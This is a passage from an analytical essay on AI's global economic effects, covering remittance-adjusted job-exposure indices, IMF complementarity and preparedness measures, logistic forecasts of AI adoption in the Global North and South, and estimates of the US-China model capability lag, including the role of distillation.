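Some households depend on jobs in another country. If AI reduces the demand for migrant workers there, they may send less money home, even if few people in the home country use AI. Murugan and colleagues adjust their index for these payments, called remittances. They print no formula for the adjustment, but their result for Tajikistan fits an average of exposure in the countries that the money comes from:

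rᵢ = Σₖ sᵢₖnₖ

where sᵢₖ is the share of country i's remittances that comes from country k, and nₖ is country k's own exposure.

Tajikistan received $6.80 billion in remittances in 2024, equal to 47.9% of its GDP. The World Bank estimates that 79% of its remittances in 2021 came from Russia. Applying that share to the 2024 figure puts remittances from Russia at almost 38% of GDP, compared with 37% in the paper's abstract. Tajikistan's direct exposure is 0.222 and Russia's is 0.298, so Russia contributes 0.79 × 0.298 = 0.235 to Tajikistan's remittance-adjusted score. The other source countries, including Germany at 0.333, must average about 0.31 for the total to reach the published 0.300. The adjustment moves Tajikistan from the 21st percentile to about the 75th.

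That is too large a move if the adjusted score is supposed to describe the whole economy, because the formula drops domestic work entirely. Remittances come on top of GDP, so a combined average would give domestic work a weight of 100 and remittances a weight of 47.9:

(100 × 0.222 + 47.9 × 0.300) / 147.9 = 0.247

On this calculation, which is not in the paper, Tajikistan would be near the middle of the 141 countries.

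The adjustment raises the score of 18 of the 19 countries where remittances exceed 10% of GDP. This is unsurprising, since migrants usually move to richer countries, which are more exposed. The formula assumes that migrants have the same mix of jobs as everyone else in the host country. If most Tajiks in Russia work on building sites, AI that replaces Russian office workers may affect them only indirectly, for example by reducing the demand for new offices. The 79% figure is estimated from the number of migrants in each country, not from records of payments, and it predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

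The remittance channel still deserves attention from governments that rely on this income. In Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador, remittances equal about a quarter of GDP, and more than 80% of the money comes from the United States. An index based only on domestic jobs would leave out the effect a weaker American labour market could have on households in these countries.

### Complementarity and preparedness

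The International Monetary Fund (IMF) also considers whether AI would help or replace people in exposed jobs, and whether a country is ready to use it. According to IMF training slides (2024), its measure of complementarity, meaning how far AI is likely to support workers, combines six groups of job characteristics: communication, responsibility, physical conditions, the consequences of errors and decisions, routine, and skills. Judges and clerks are both highly exposed, but laws and social norms make it unlikely that AI will replace judges, while clerks have little such protection.

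The best-known estimates, by Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues in *Gen-AI* (2024), are that 40% of jobs worldwide and about 60% in advanced economies are exposed to AI, as reported in The Astana Times' *IMF Sheds Light on Global AI Trends*. AI might harm workers in about half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies. Melina (2024), in *Mapping the World's Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Shows Prospects Diverge*, estimates that AI could endanger 33% of all jobs in advanced economies and 24% in emerging ones.

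The 60% is not comparable with the 0.32 that Murugan and colleagues give the United States, because they average the scores of all jobs, while the IMF counts the jobs that score above a cutoff. The IMF's cutoff is the median score, so a job is highly exposed only relative to other jobs, and the count would not rise if AI became better at all of them equally.

Complementarity bears more directly than exposure alone on who might lose work, but measuring it requires a judgement about what societies will allow. A country short of judges might let AI decide small claims, while another might protect clerks' jobs by law. The IMF's exposure scores are also based on a 2021 list of ten AI applications, which included image recognition, translation and video games but not long office tasks done by AI agents.

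The IMF has a separate preparedness index, which rates 174 economies on digital infrastructure, skills and labour market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation. Rich countries tend to score high on both preparedness and exposure, and Cazzaniga and colleagues expect them to experience the benefits and harms of AI sooner. Low exposure may protect a poor country's jobs for a while, but if the country is also badly prepared, its firms could miss the productivity gains that others get. A forecaster who used preparedness to predict adoption would probably have the same problem as with exposure, since both are hard to separate from income.

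RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, lists access to chips, computing power, data and foreign partners as a further condition. Measures of exposure and preparedness leave out this access, as the June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models showed in Europe.

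## Adoption curves: who uses AI, and whether the gap is closing

Exposure scores describe people's jobs but don't measure how many people use AI or how fast that number is growing. Microsoft publishes estimates of AI use for 147 economies, according to Blu Radio's *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica*. Microsoft groups these economies into a richer Global North and a developing Global South. Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) reported that 28.8% of working-age people in the North and 16.2% in the South used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. The gap had grown from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points in a year.

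The world average was 18.8%, which implies that only about a fifth of the world's working-age people live in the North. Roughly two thirds of all users therefore live in the South, despite its lower rate of use.

### The logistic curve

People often take up a technology because they see others using it. Growth is slow at first because there are few users to copy, and slow again at the end because few people are left to join. The logistic model combines the two effects:

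dy/dt = k · y · (1 − y/L)

Here y is the share of people who use the technology, L is the ceiling that the share approaches, and k is the speed. With a ceiling of 100% and a speed of 0.5 per year, adoption grows by 4.5 points a year when 10% of people are users, 12.5 points at 50%, and 4.5 points again at 90%. The solution is the S-curve:

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

The third parameter, m, is the date when adoption reaches half its ceiling. Changing m moves the whole curve earlier or later, so a later m represents a later start.

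Early data provide very little information about the ceiling. The table shows three logistic curves that all pass through the South's 13.1% in June 2025 and 16.2% in June 2026. Each of Microsoft's figures is taken as the level at the end of its period.

| Assumed ceiling | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14.6% | 15.4% | 40% |
| 50% | 14.6% | 15.4% | 34% |
| 30% | 14.6% | 15.4% | 27% |
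| Microsoft's estimate | 14.1% | 15.4% | |

The curves match to the first decimal place over the year of data but eventually end up 13 points apart. The ceiling can't be estimated until adoption growth slows for a sustained period, which hasn't yet happened in the South.

Countries further along the curve give mixed evidence about where adoption will level off. Norway gained only 4.1 points in the year to June 2026, reaching 49.4%, which might mean it is approaching a ceiling not far above half. The United Arab Emirates, however, gained 13.9 points and reached 73.3%. Ceilings can also rise as internet access spreads. Only 65.7% of people in the South have access, so the share using online chatbots cannot currently exceed that level.

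### How Microsoft estimates the number of users

Microsoft starts with telemetry, the usage records that software sends back to its maker, and adjusts it for each country's mix of devices and operating systems, internet access and population. In a much simplified example, if 30% of the computer users Microsoft observes in a country use AI, and 60% of the population is online, the estimated share of the population using AI is 0.30 × 0.60 = 18%.

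Microsoft's estimate assumes that the people it can't observe behave like those it can. The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* reports that the data come mainly from Windows computers and products such as Bing and Copilot, and only partly capture Apple devices. In a country where most people go online by phone, Windows users may be unusually well-paid office workers, which would make the estimate too high, but it would be too low if people there mostly use AI on their phones.

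Consolidated data were also lacking for China, Russia and Iran, although Microsoft put adoption in China at 16.4% in the first quarter. The services Microsoft plans to add in its next edition could therefore disrupt the whole series. If Microsoft counts China in the South, where it would make up nearly a quarter of the working-age population, raising China's figure by five points would lift the group's average by more than a point. That is more than the South gained in the second quarter. A forecaster who fitted one curve across the change would mistake the effect of counting more services for faster adoption.

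### When will the South reach 27.5%?

The North stood at 27.5% in March 2026, when the South stood at 15.4%. To estimate when the South will reach the same level, a forecaster can convert the shares to log-odds:

ln(y / (1 − y))

An adoption share of 20% means one user for every four non-users, so the odds are 0.25 and the log-odds are −1.39. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, log-odds rise by the same amount every year, so a forecaster can extend a straight line.

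In log-odds, the South's 15.4% is −1.70 and the target of 27.5% is −0.97, a gap of 0.73. The South's log-odds had risen by 0.103 in the quarter since December 2025, and at that pace it would reach the target in another 7.1 quarters, or 1.8 years. In the half-year before that, they had risen by only 0.085, a pace at which it would take 8.6 half-years, or 4.3 years. The June 2026 figures give a third estimate.

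| Period that sets the pace | Rise in the South's log-odds | Remaining wait | South reaches 27.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to December 2025 | 0.085 in six months | 4.3 years from March 2026 | Mid-2030 |
| December 2025 to March 2026 | 0.103 in three months | 1.8 years from March 2026 | January 2028 |
| March to June 2026 | 0.060 in three months | 2.8 years from June 2026 | Spring 2029 |

Extending the 2025 pace from March 2026 gives 16.0% for June, while extending the faster early 2026 pace gives 16.8%. Microsoft's estimate for June was 16.2%, closer to the slower pace. Even so, one more quarter of data moved both forecast dates by more than a year, in opposite directions.

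Some of this instability may come from how Microsoft reports the data. It switched from half-yearly to quarterly figures at the start of 2026. If each figure describes the middle of its period rather than the end, the first-quarter figure comes four and a half months after the previous one, not three, and the 1.8 years becomes 2.7. Microsoft labels its map for that quarter "March 2026", which suggests the three-month interval is right but doesn't confirm it.

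Rounding also adds uncertainty. The South's latest gain of 0.8 points could be anything from 0.7 to 0.9, so the wait could be anywhere from 2.5 to 3.2 years.

All of these dates assume that adoption has a ceiling of 100%. At the past year's average pace, the wait from June 2026 is 2.7 years with that ceiling and 5.4 years with a ceiling of 30%. The data don't support an estimate much more precise than 2028 to 2032, and adoption in the North will have risen further by then.

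### Is the gap closing?

How the gap between the two groups has changed depends partly on the measure. It has clearly widened in percentage points but hardly changed as a ratio.

| | June 2025 | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
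| North divided by South | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

In the latest quarter, the North gained more points, but the South grew faster relative to its own level (5.2% compared with 4.7%). The small difference between these growth rates could be due to rounding.

How many years the South is behind is harder to calculate, because the North was already well above the South's present level of 16.2% when the series began. If the North grew as fast before June 2025 as it did afterwards, it passed 16.2% in early 2024. The South would then be about 2.4 years behind, compared with 2.2 a year earlier. This slight widening depends entirely on the assumed growth before the data begin.

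The gap between two countries can also widen in percentage points while narrowing as a ratio. Thailand's user share rose by 36% between June 2025 and March 2026, one of the fastest increases in the world. It reached only 12.4%, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026), so it must have started at about 9%. Over the same months, the UAE's share rose from 59.4% to 70.1%. Thailand's gap with the UAE grew from 50 to 58 points, while the ratio between their shares fell from 6.5 to 5.7.

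In the first half of an S-curve, the gap in percentage points normally widens even if the follower stays the same number of years behind. For example, if a follower repeats the leader's path three years later, with a logistic growth rate of 0.5 per year, it is at 5% when the leader reaches 20%, a gap of 15 points. The gap is 33 points when the leader reaches 80% and 14 when it reaches 95%. Over the same period, the ratio of the leader's adoption to the follower's falls steadily from 3.8 to 1.2. Microsoft's headline that the divide is growing is correct in percentage points, but it is weak evidence that the South will stay behind.

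### Access and income

Microsoft attributes the divide between the Global North and South mainly to differences in electricity, internet access and digital skills. It reports that 98.1% of people in the North have electricity, compared with 88.9% in the South, and that 90.1% in the North have internet access, compared with 65.7% in the South. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to take part in an AI economy.

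By a rough calculation, about 30.5% of internet users in the North and 23.4% in the South used AI in the first quarter of 2026. Counting only internet users lowers the North-South ratio from 1.79 to 1.30, which suggests that internet access accounts for a little over half of the proportional gap. However, part of this result follows from Microsoft's method, which uses internet access to calculate adoption. The data therefore cannot be used to test independently whether new connections produce new AI users.

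Income is closely tied to access, and Murugan and colleagues found that it alone explained 60% of the variation between countries in Microsoft's series. A person in a poor country may lack a computer, or a credit card to pay for a subscription, as well as an internet connection. These problems tend to occur together, so national data can't show how much adoption would rise if a government fixed just one of them.

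### Language

South Korea and Japan already had fast internet and high incomes, so they are useful cases for judging the effect of language. South Korea's user share rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 40.6% a year later. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) reports that on a benchmark taken from the Korean university entrance exam, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100.

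Microsoft also credits government policy and an April 2025 craze for pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. The craze brought in millions of first-time users, but the timing suggests that language or policy is the more likely cause of the later growth. South Korea's largest recorded jump was 6.4 points in the first quarter of 2026, almost a year after the craze and a few months after GPT-5's release in August 2025. But the government turned its national AI coordinating body into a cross-ministry strategy committee in September 2025, so the effects of better Korean and new policy are hard to separate.

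In Japan, the gap between English and Japanese scores on a broad academic test shrank from 20 points with GPT-3.5 to 9 with GPT-4o. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English. Japan's AI user share grew by 34% between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and then from 22.5% to 24.7% in the next quarter, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Microsoft claims Japan's growth in the first quarter was more than three times the global average, but by its own figures, 3.4 points for Japan and 1.5 globally, it was a little over twice.

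These cases make it plausible that better language support speeds up adoption where people already have devices and connections. They are weaker evidence about countries whose languages have little text for training AI models, and Microsoft notes that Korean is not one of those languages. In *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide*, Microsoft calls language a major barrier across the Global South, especially where people depend on a local language for essential services.

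### Free and open-weight models

Free models can raise adoption by removing the cost of a subscription. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its model's weights in 2025 and offered a free chatbot. Microsoft estimates DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. It also estimates that DeepSeek's use in Africa is two to four times that in other regions. American services are restricted or hard to obtain in several of these places, and Huawei helped promote DeepSeek in Africa.

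Market share doesn't show how many of these people would otherwise have gone without AI. Most probably used the free chatbot rather than running the model themselves, so the lack of a fee may have mattered more to them than the open weights. The weights matter more to local developers, who can adapt a model to their own language and make it small enough to work offline. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, with no signal. Mozilla campaigns for open software, and one application is weak evidence about national adoption. If such uses spread, though, Microsoft's telemetry could easily miss them.

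### Users and amount of use

The United States has the leading AI developers but is not a leading user of AI. It ranked 23rd in the first half of 2025, fell to 24th, and rose to 21st in the first quarter of 2026, with 31.3% of working-age people using AI. Language can't be the reason, because models have handled English best. Low trust may have contributed. A survey that Microsoft cites found that 32% of Americans trust AI, compared with about 67% of people in the UAE. But trust is about as low in Western Europe, where France and Ireland have adoption rates close to 50%.

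America has the most paying ChatGPT subscribers, according to OpenAI's data, and South Korea was second in late 2025. A total favours large, rich countries, but South Korea has fewer people than Japan, Germany or Britain. Its position suggests that many Koreans use AI enough to pay for it, which a count of users cannot show.

In Anthropic's data, use of its Claude models also varies far more between countries than Microsoft's user shares do. In the regressions by Murugan and colleagues, the same rise in exposure was associated with 12 times as much Claude use per person but only about 20 percentage points more adoption. A rise in adoption from 15% to 35%, for instance, means only 2.3 times as many users. Users in richer countries may use AI much more heavily, or Claude may appeal particularly to programmers and office workers, who are more common there. Data from a single company aren't enough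 to distinguish between these explanations.

With earlier technologies, too, the delay before poor countries adopted them shrank, but differences in how intensively countries used them grew. The South could therefore match the North's share of AI users and still do much less with AI. Forecasting this difference would require data over time on hours of use, paid subscriptions or tasks completed in every country, which Microsoft's measure does not include.

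Copilot conversations show only part of how people use AI. Blu Radio reports that in economies like Colombia's, questions about homework are 32.3% more common than the world average and those about learning new skills are 29.2% more common, while users in the North more often look for information, advice and things to buy. Students who learn with AI now may use it at work later, but the economic effect could take years to appear and would depend on whether employers adopt it.

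Microsoft warns that a high share of AI users doesn't by itself mean higher productivity, according to Világgazdaság's *Van valami, amiben Magyarország maga mögé utasította az egész régiót* (2026). In its survey of 20,000 workers in ten countries, factors such as company culture and support from managers were more than twice as strongly related to AI's perceived impact as workers' own attitudes and behaviour. The survey included only people who already used AI and recorded their impressions rather than their output.

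## The capability lag between the United States and China

Most AI users worldwide use a model from the United States or China, so the gap between the two countries' models affects what everyone else can get and how soon. Since 2023, every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has been American. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Yet the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 led to headlines such as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

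### Looking backward and looking forward

The backward-looking lag is the time since frontier models were as capable as the follower's best model is now. Researchers can calculate it from past releases. The forward-looking lag is the time until the follower reaches today's frontier, so estimating it requires a forecast.

The two are equal as long as both countries improve at the same steady pace. They differ when the leader speeds up, as in this invented example:

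| Date | Leader's score | Follower's score |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 150 | 144 |
| July 2026 | 156 | 150 |
| January 2027 | 168 | 156 |
| July 2027 | | 162 |
| January 2028 | | 168 |

In July 2026, both lags are six months. The leader then doubles its pace to two points a month, while the follower continues at one. In January 2027 the follower has 156 points, which the leader had six months earlier, so the backward-looking lag hasn't changed. But the follower won't reach the leader's 168 points until January 2028, so the forward-looking lag has grown to 12 months. It would stay at six months only if the follower also doubled its pace from January 2027.

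The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated both lags for Kimi K3. Its preliminary ECI score of 155.5 fell between those of two American models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out 5.3 and 4.4 months before it, so the backward-looking lag is between 4.4 and 5.3 months. Comparing trend lines through each country's releases gives a lag of 6.1 months. This method depends less on the timing of single releases, but it could hide a real break in the trend.

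The target for the forward-looking lag was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026 and whose score scaling01 puts at 161. The Chinese trend line reaches 161 in March 2027, 11 months after the Mythos release, with a 90% interval of about 9 to 14 months. That interval is too narrow because it treats 161 as certain, when the score could plausibly be anywhere from 158 to 166. Measured instead from Kimi K3's release in July 2026, the remaining wait was less than eight months.

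### Current estimates

Researchers and officials have published many estimates of the lag, some in months and some as percentages. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) reported Epoch AI's comparison of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A US government evaluation that spring found a lag of eight months. NDTV reported the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of the lag on hacking tasks.

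Stanford's AI Index used preference ratings, which come from people comparing two models' answers and picking the better one. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gives one figure from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence and another from Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

| Source | Date | Method | Chinese models behind by |
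|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 onwards | ECI, average | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, as reported by Tom's Hardware | Autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 against Claude Opus 5.5 | 6–7 months |
| US government | Spring 2026 | Government evaluation | 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, as reported by NDTV | Summer 2026 | Hacking tasks | 4–7 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 on the ECI | 4.4–5.3 months |
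| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Zhang, in China Daily | October 2026 | Expert judgement | 2–3 months |
| Stanford AI Index | March 2026 | Preference ratings | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | October 2026 | Benchmark scores | About 3% |

The same author published the two estimates for Kimi K3 in the same week, and one is more than three times the other. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, gives 58% of the weight in its index to AI agents and short coding problems, and Chinese developers are strong in both. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Depending on the skill, Kimi K3 was between one month and more than seven months behind. A forecaster interested in cyberattacks should use the British estimate rather than a general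 index, though it covers only that field. The lag there had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

An estimate of the lag made just after a big Chinese release will also tend to be low. Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which one frontier developer jumps ahead with a new kind of model and the others then work out how it was done. It finds that the time open-weight models take to match the first closed model of a generation has halved with each generation. If this continued, the lag would soon be very short, but the trend is based on only a few generations.

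All these lags are measured from public release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the American lead is about two months longer than they suggest, because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally before releasing them, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. Anthropic's staff, for example, had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its partners did.

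### How a gap can be both 3% and five months

Kimi K3 scored 155.5 on the ECI, 2.8% below the 160 of Claude Fable 5, the best American model on general release at the time. On the same index, Kimi K3 was four to five months behind. The percentage is small because even weak models score well above zero on this scale. Adding 100 points to every score would reduce the gap to 1.7% without changing the lag in months. According to scaling01, OpenAI's scores have been rising by 14.3 points a year, and at that pace it takes almost four months to gain 4.5 points.

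Preference ratings have the same problem. If the leading model has a rating of 1,500, a 2.7% deficit is about 40 points. On the chess-style scale common in such rankings, a 40-point lead means people prefer the leader's answer 56% of the time. Two models released half a year apart can easily be that close, because both already handle most everyday requests well.

Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 15% early in 2026 to 9% in May, 6% in July (The Next Web, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*) and about 3% in October. Some of this fall is probably real catch-up, but on any test with a maximum score, the gap also shrinks as the leader nears the maximum. In November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best American one 65, a gap of 28%. Artificial Analysis had recently added tests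 on which Chinese models do worse, and American developers had released stronger models. The gap between the models can't have grown from 3% to 28% in a few weeks, so most of the difference must come from the tests.

The choice of index can reverse a forecast. When scaling01 extended the trends in July, it projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, and that Moonshot would pass Anthropic as early as February. On the ECI, it projected that they would never catch up, because Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year (18 without Mythos Preview) while Moonshot gained 14 and Zhipu 16. The November scores fit the ECI forecast better, although the change of tests makes them hard to compare with July's.

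### Converting compute into months

American developers have far more chips than Chinese ones, so a lag of six or seven months is surprisingly short. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that the lag would be about 13 months if it depended on compute alone. According to ChinaTalk's description of the work, IFP based this on how capability has risen with compute in the past and on the leading American developers having about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what Chinese developers rent abroad.

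An adapted version of the earlier formula for training budgets helps to check this. Effective compute is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows g-fold each year, and the follower has 1/R as much. The follower is then where the leader was when the leader had 1/R of its present amount:

lag in months = 12 × ln(R) / ln(g)

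For a 16-fold advantage to equal 13 months, g has to be about 13. This growth rate is derived from IFP's result, so it shows what the estimate requires but cannot confirm it. Growth of 13-fold a year is fast but plausible. Rising training budgets (3.5-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold a year) together give almost 10-fold growth, and the rest would require each dollar to buy about 30% more computing every year.

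Halving the American advantage to eight-fold would shorten the lead from 13 months to just under 10. Halving the advantage again, to four-fold, would shorten the lead by about another three months.

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a November 2025 blog post from Astral Codex Ten, converts compute into time differently, treating a ten-fold compute advantage as a lead of one to two years. This corresponds to effective compute growing between 3.2-fold and 10-fold a year.

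| Yearly growth in effective compute | Lead from 10 times the compute | Lead from 16 times the compute | Loss from halving the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold (a ten-fold advantage is worth two years) | 24 months | 29 months | 7 months |
| 10-fold (a ten-fold advantage is worth one year) | 12 months | 14 months | 4 months |
| 13-fold (implied by IFP) | 11 months | 13 months | 3 months |

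An advantage in chips therefore gives a shorter lead when AI is advancing quickly. The compute ratio is also uncertain. Epoch AI's count by location implies an American advantage of only about seven-fold, which would mean a nine-month lead at IFP's growth rate. IFP's ratio of 16 is probably better for this purpose because it compares the companies that train frontier models, but it depends on knowing how much compute those companies rent.

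The formula also assumes that developers in both countries have equally good algorithms. If Chinese developers' algorithms were a year out of date, their total disadvantage would be 45-fold rather than 16-fold, and the lag would be 18 months. The 13-month lag calculated from compute alone may therefore already include the benefit Chinese developers get from reading American research.

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argues that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening export controls and stopping unauthorised distillation. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both measures. Under the formula with 13-fold growth, the 16-fold advantage is already enough for a 12-month lead if distillation stops. A 24-month lead would require about 170 times China's effective compute, which seems out of reach within two years unless Chinese companies lose nearly all their foreign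 chips.

### How much of the gap distillation recovers

IFP estimates that distillation shortens the 13-month lag by about 6.5 months. Halving the lag takes four times as much compute, because the lag depends on the logarithm of the compute ratio, so 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit, compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington similarly thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. But the article puts the current lag at three to six months, so doubling it would add less than the 6.5 months IFP estimates.

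The practice is well documented, mostly by American developers. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had exchanged more than 16 million messages with its Claude models. In September it reported more than 180 million messages from five Chinese firms over five months. Alibaba accounted for 151 million of the messages Anthropic has disclosed, and its campaign concentrated on software engineering and long tasks, as ChinaTalk notes.

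*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, cites an estimate that the first 16 million exchanges contained 150–400 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). It compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used for one stage of training its R1 model, and concludes that each company collected orders of magnitude more. Divided among the three companies, the estimate averages 8 to 21 times as much for each, which is closer to one order of magnitude. That is still a lot of data, but its volume doesn't show how much it improved the models.

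CNAS also argues that companies in such a competitive market would not spend money on distillation if it did not pay. This is good evidence that distillation helps, but not that it is worth six months, because a company would also use it for a modest saving. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), Beren, who works at the AI developer Zyphra, describes it as largely a saving. Chinese developers could hire experts to write training data, but using another model's answers is much cheaper. Beren adds that this material mostly prepares a model for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct solutions. The large gains, according to Beren, come from that later stage. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* also describes the impact of the campaigns in Anthropic's first report as very mixed.

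Experiments provide more direct evidence. DeepSeek raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8% by training it on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that models made in the same way needed several times less initial training compute to reach a given score on GPQA, a science test, and at least hundreds of times less on a mathematics test. This large difference suggests that a few benchmarks are a poor guide to the general effect. Results also worsened as the student model got smaller. On GPQA, R1 scored 71.5%, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

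Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces a ten-fold compute gap several-fold without closing it. If "several-fold" means three- to five-fold, the formula with 13-fold growth converts this reduction to five to seven and a half months, which is close to IFP's figure. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both groups rely on the R1 experiments, in which small models learned from a much larger one. Moonshot has a different task, which is to build very large models that compete with the American ones.

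CNAS concedes that nobody can cleanly measure the effect of American data on Chinese models. A proper test would train the same Chinese model with and without the data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require material that the companies keep secret. Chinese models come closest to American ones in coding and science, where answers may be easier to imitate. But a company short of compute would also choose to work on these skills first, so the pattern doesn't show how much imitation contributed.

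### Denials and doubts in China

The Chinese government denies the American accusation, and several leading Chinese developers deny that they owe their progress to distillation. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai argues that American policymakers have turned an ordinary technique into a political and security issue. Distillation is common, and American developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is mainly about permission and scale, so the denials are of little help in estimating how many months the technique saves Chinese developers.

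Some people in Chinese AI describe distillation as a dependence. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. Chinese press accounts paraphrase him as saying that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to overtake. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan, has said that Chinese companies must stop relying on shortcuts. These remarks are more informative than official denials because they go against the speakers' interests, but they don't show how large the effect of distillation is.

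### What else could explain the short lag

If compute alone implies a 13-month lag and the measured lag is 6.5 months, the 6.5 months that IFP attributes to distillation explain the whole difference. If anything else also helps Chinese developers more than American ones, distillation must account for less than 6.5 months, unless the 13-month figure is too low.

One such cause is measurement, because developers can tune a model to well-known benchmarks, which raises its score more than its usefulness. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for Kimi K3, including 24 on vision and agents but none on the hardest mathematics, where it later proved weak on Epoch AI's test. If tuning and held-back American models hide two months of the real lag, distillation and all other causes together need to account for only 4.5 months.

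Talent is a weaker explanation for how China keeps up with the United States. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at a leading conference, but many of them work in the United States. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, cites research on 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still there in 2025. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had only a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic. China needs skilled researchers to keep up, but the United States has at least as many.

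Efficient design also matters. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argued that distillation does not fully explain Chinese progress and pointed to real innovation. DeepSeek has invented several methods for getting more out of each chip, but it publishes them, so American developers can use them too. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect companies with less compute to find better methods faster, since developers use most of their research compute for experiments.

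Copying ideas is harder to separate from distillation. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several companies built their own within months, sometimes with far less compute. They needed to know that the approach worked, but they may not have needed to train on OpenAI's answers. ChinaTalk argues that fast following as a whole is worth more than 6.5 months because late starters can also buy the same training data and practice tasks for much less. This could be true even if distillation alone is worth less than IFP estimates.

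Distillation probably shortens the lag by several months, but the evidence is too weak to say that it halves it. The American crackdown may provide a better test. In October 2026 Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the data distillers collected by 90–99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months.

The November restrictions on renting American chips complicate the test. By the formula, a developer that lost three quarters of its compute would fall back 6.5 months, the same amount that IFP attributes to distillation. Moonshot relies heavily on rented chips, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, so a longer lag at either company could result from less compute or less distillation. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, so the rental rules should affect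 it less. A much longer lag in its 2027 models would be stronger evidence that distillation had mattered, unless the change of chips itself caused the delay.

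## If American developers slow down, does China slow too?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for pacing the development of frontier AI. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Qian quotes, he argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, and that if they slow by more, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead".

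Amodei proposes that developers let in outside evaluators, then that companies in democratic countries coordinate, and ultimately that the whole world does so. He doesn't want to halt training, as Kumari (2026) explains in *AI slow down*. President Trump opposes slowing down at all. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who put America's lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

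Others reply that a country that depends on the leader's work would slow down when the leader does. MTS Live's *America First* points out that some people say both that China would overtake a slower America and that Chinese progress comes from copying American models. If copying matters enough, slowing American models might slow everyone's, even without a treaty. The author calls this speculation. Hindustan Times reports a comparison of China to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

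### Limiting compute and automated research

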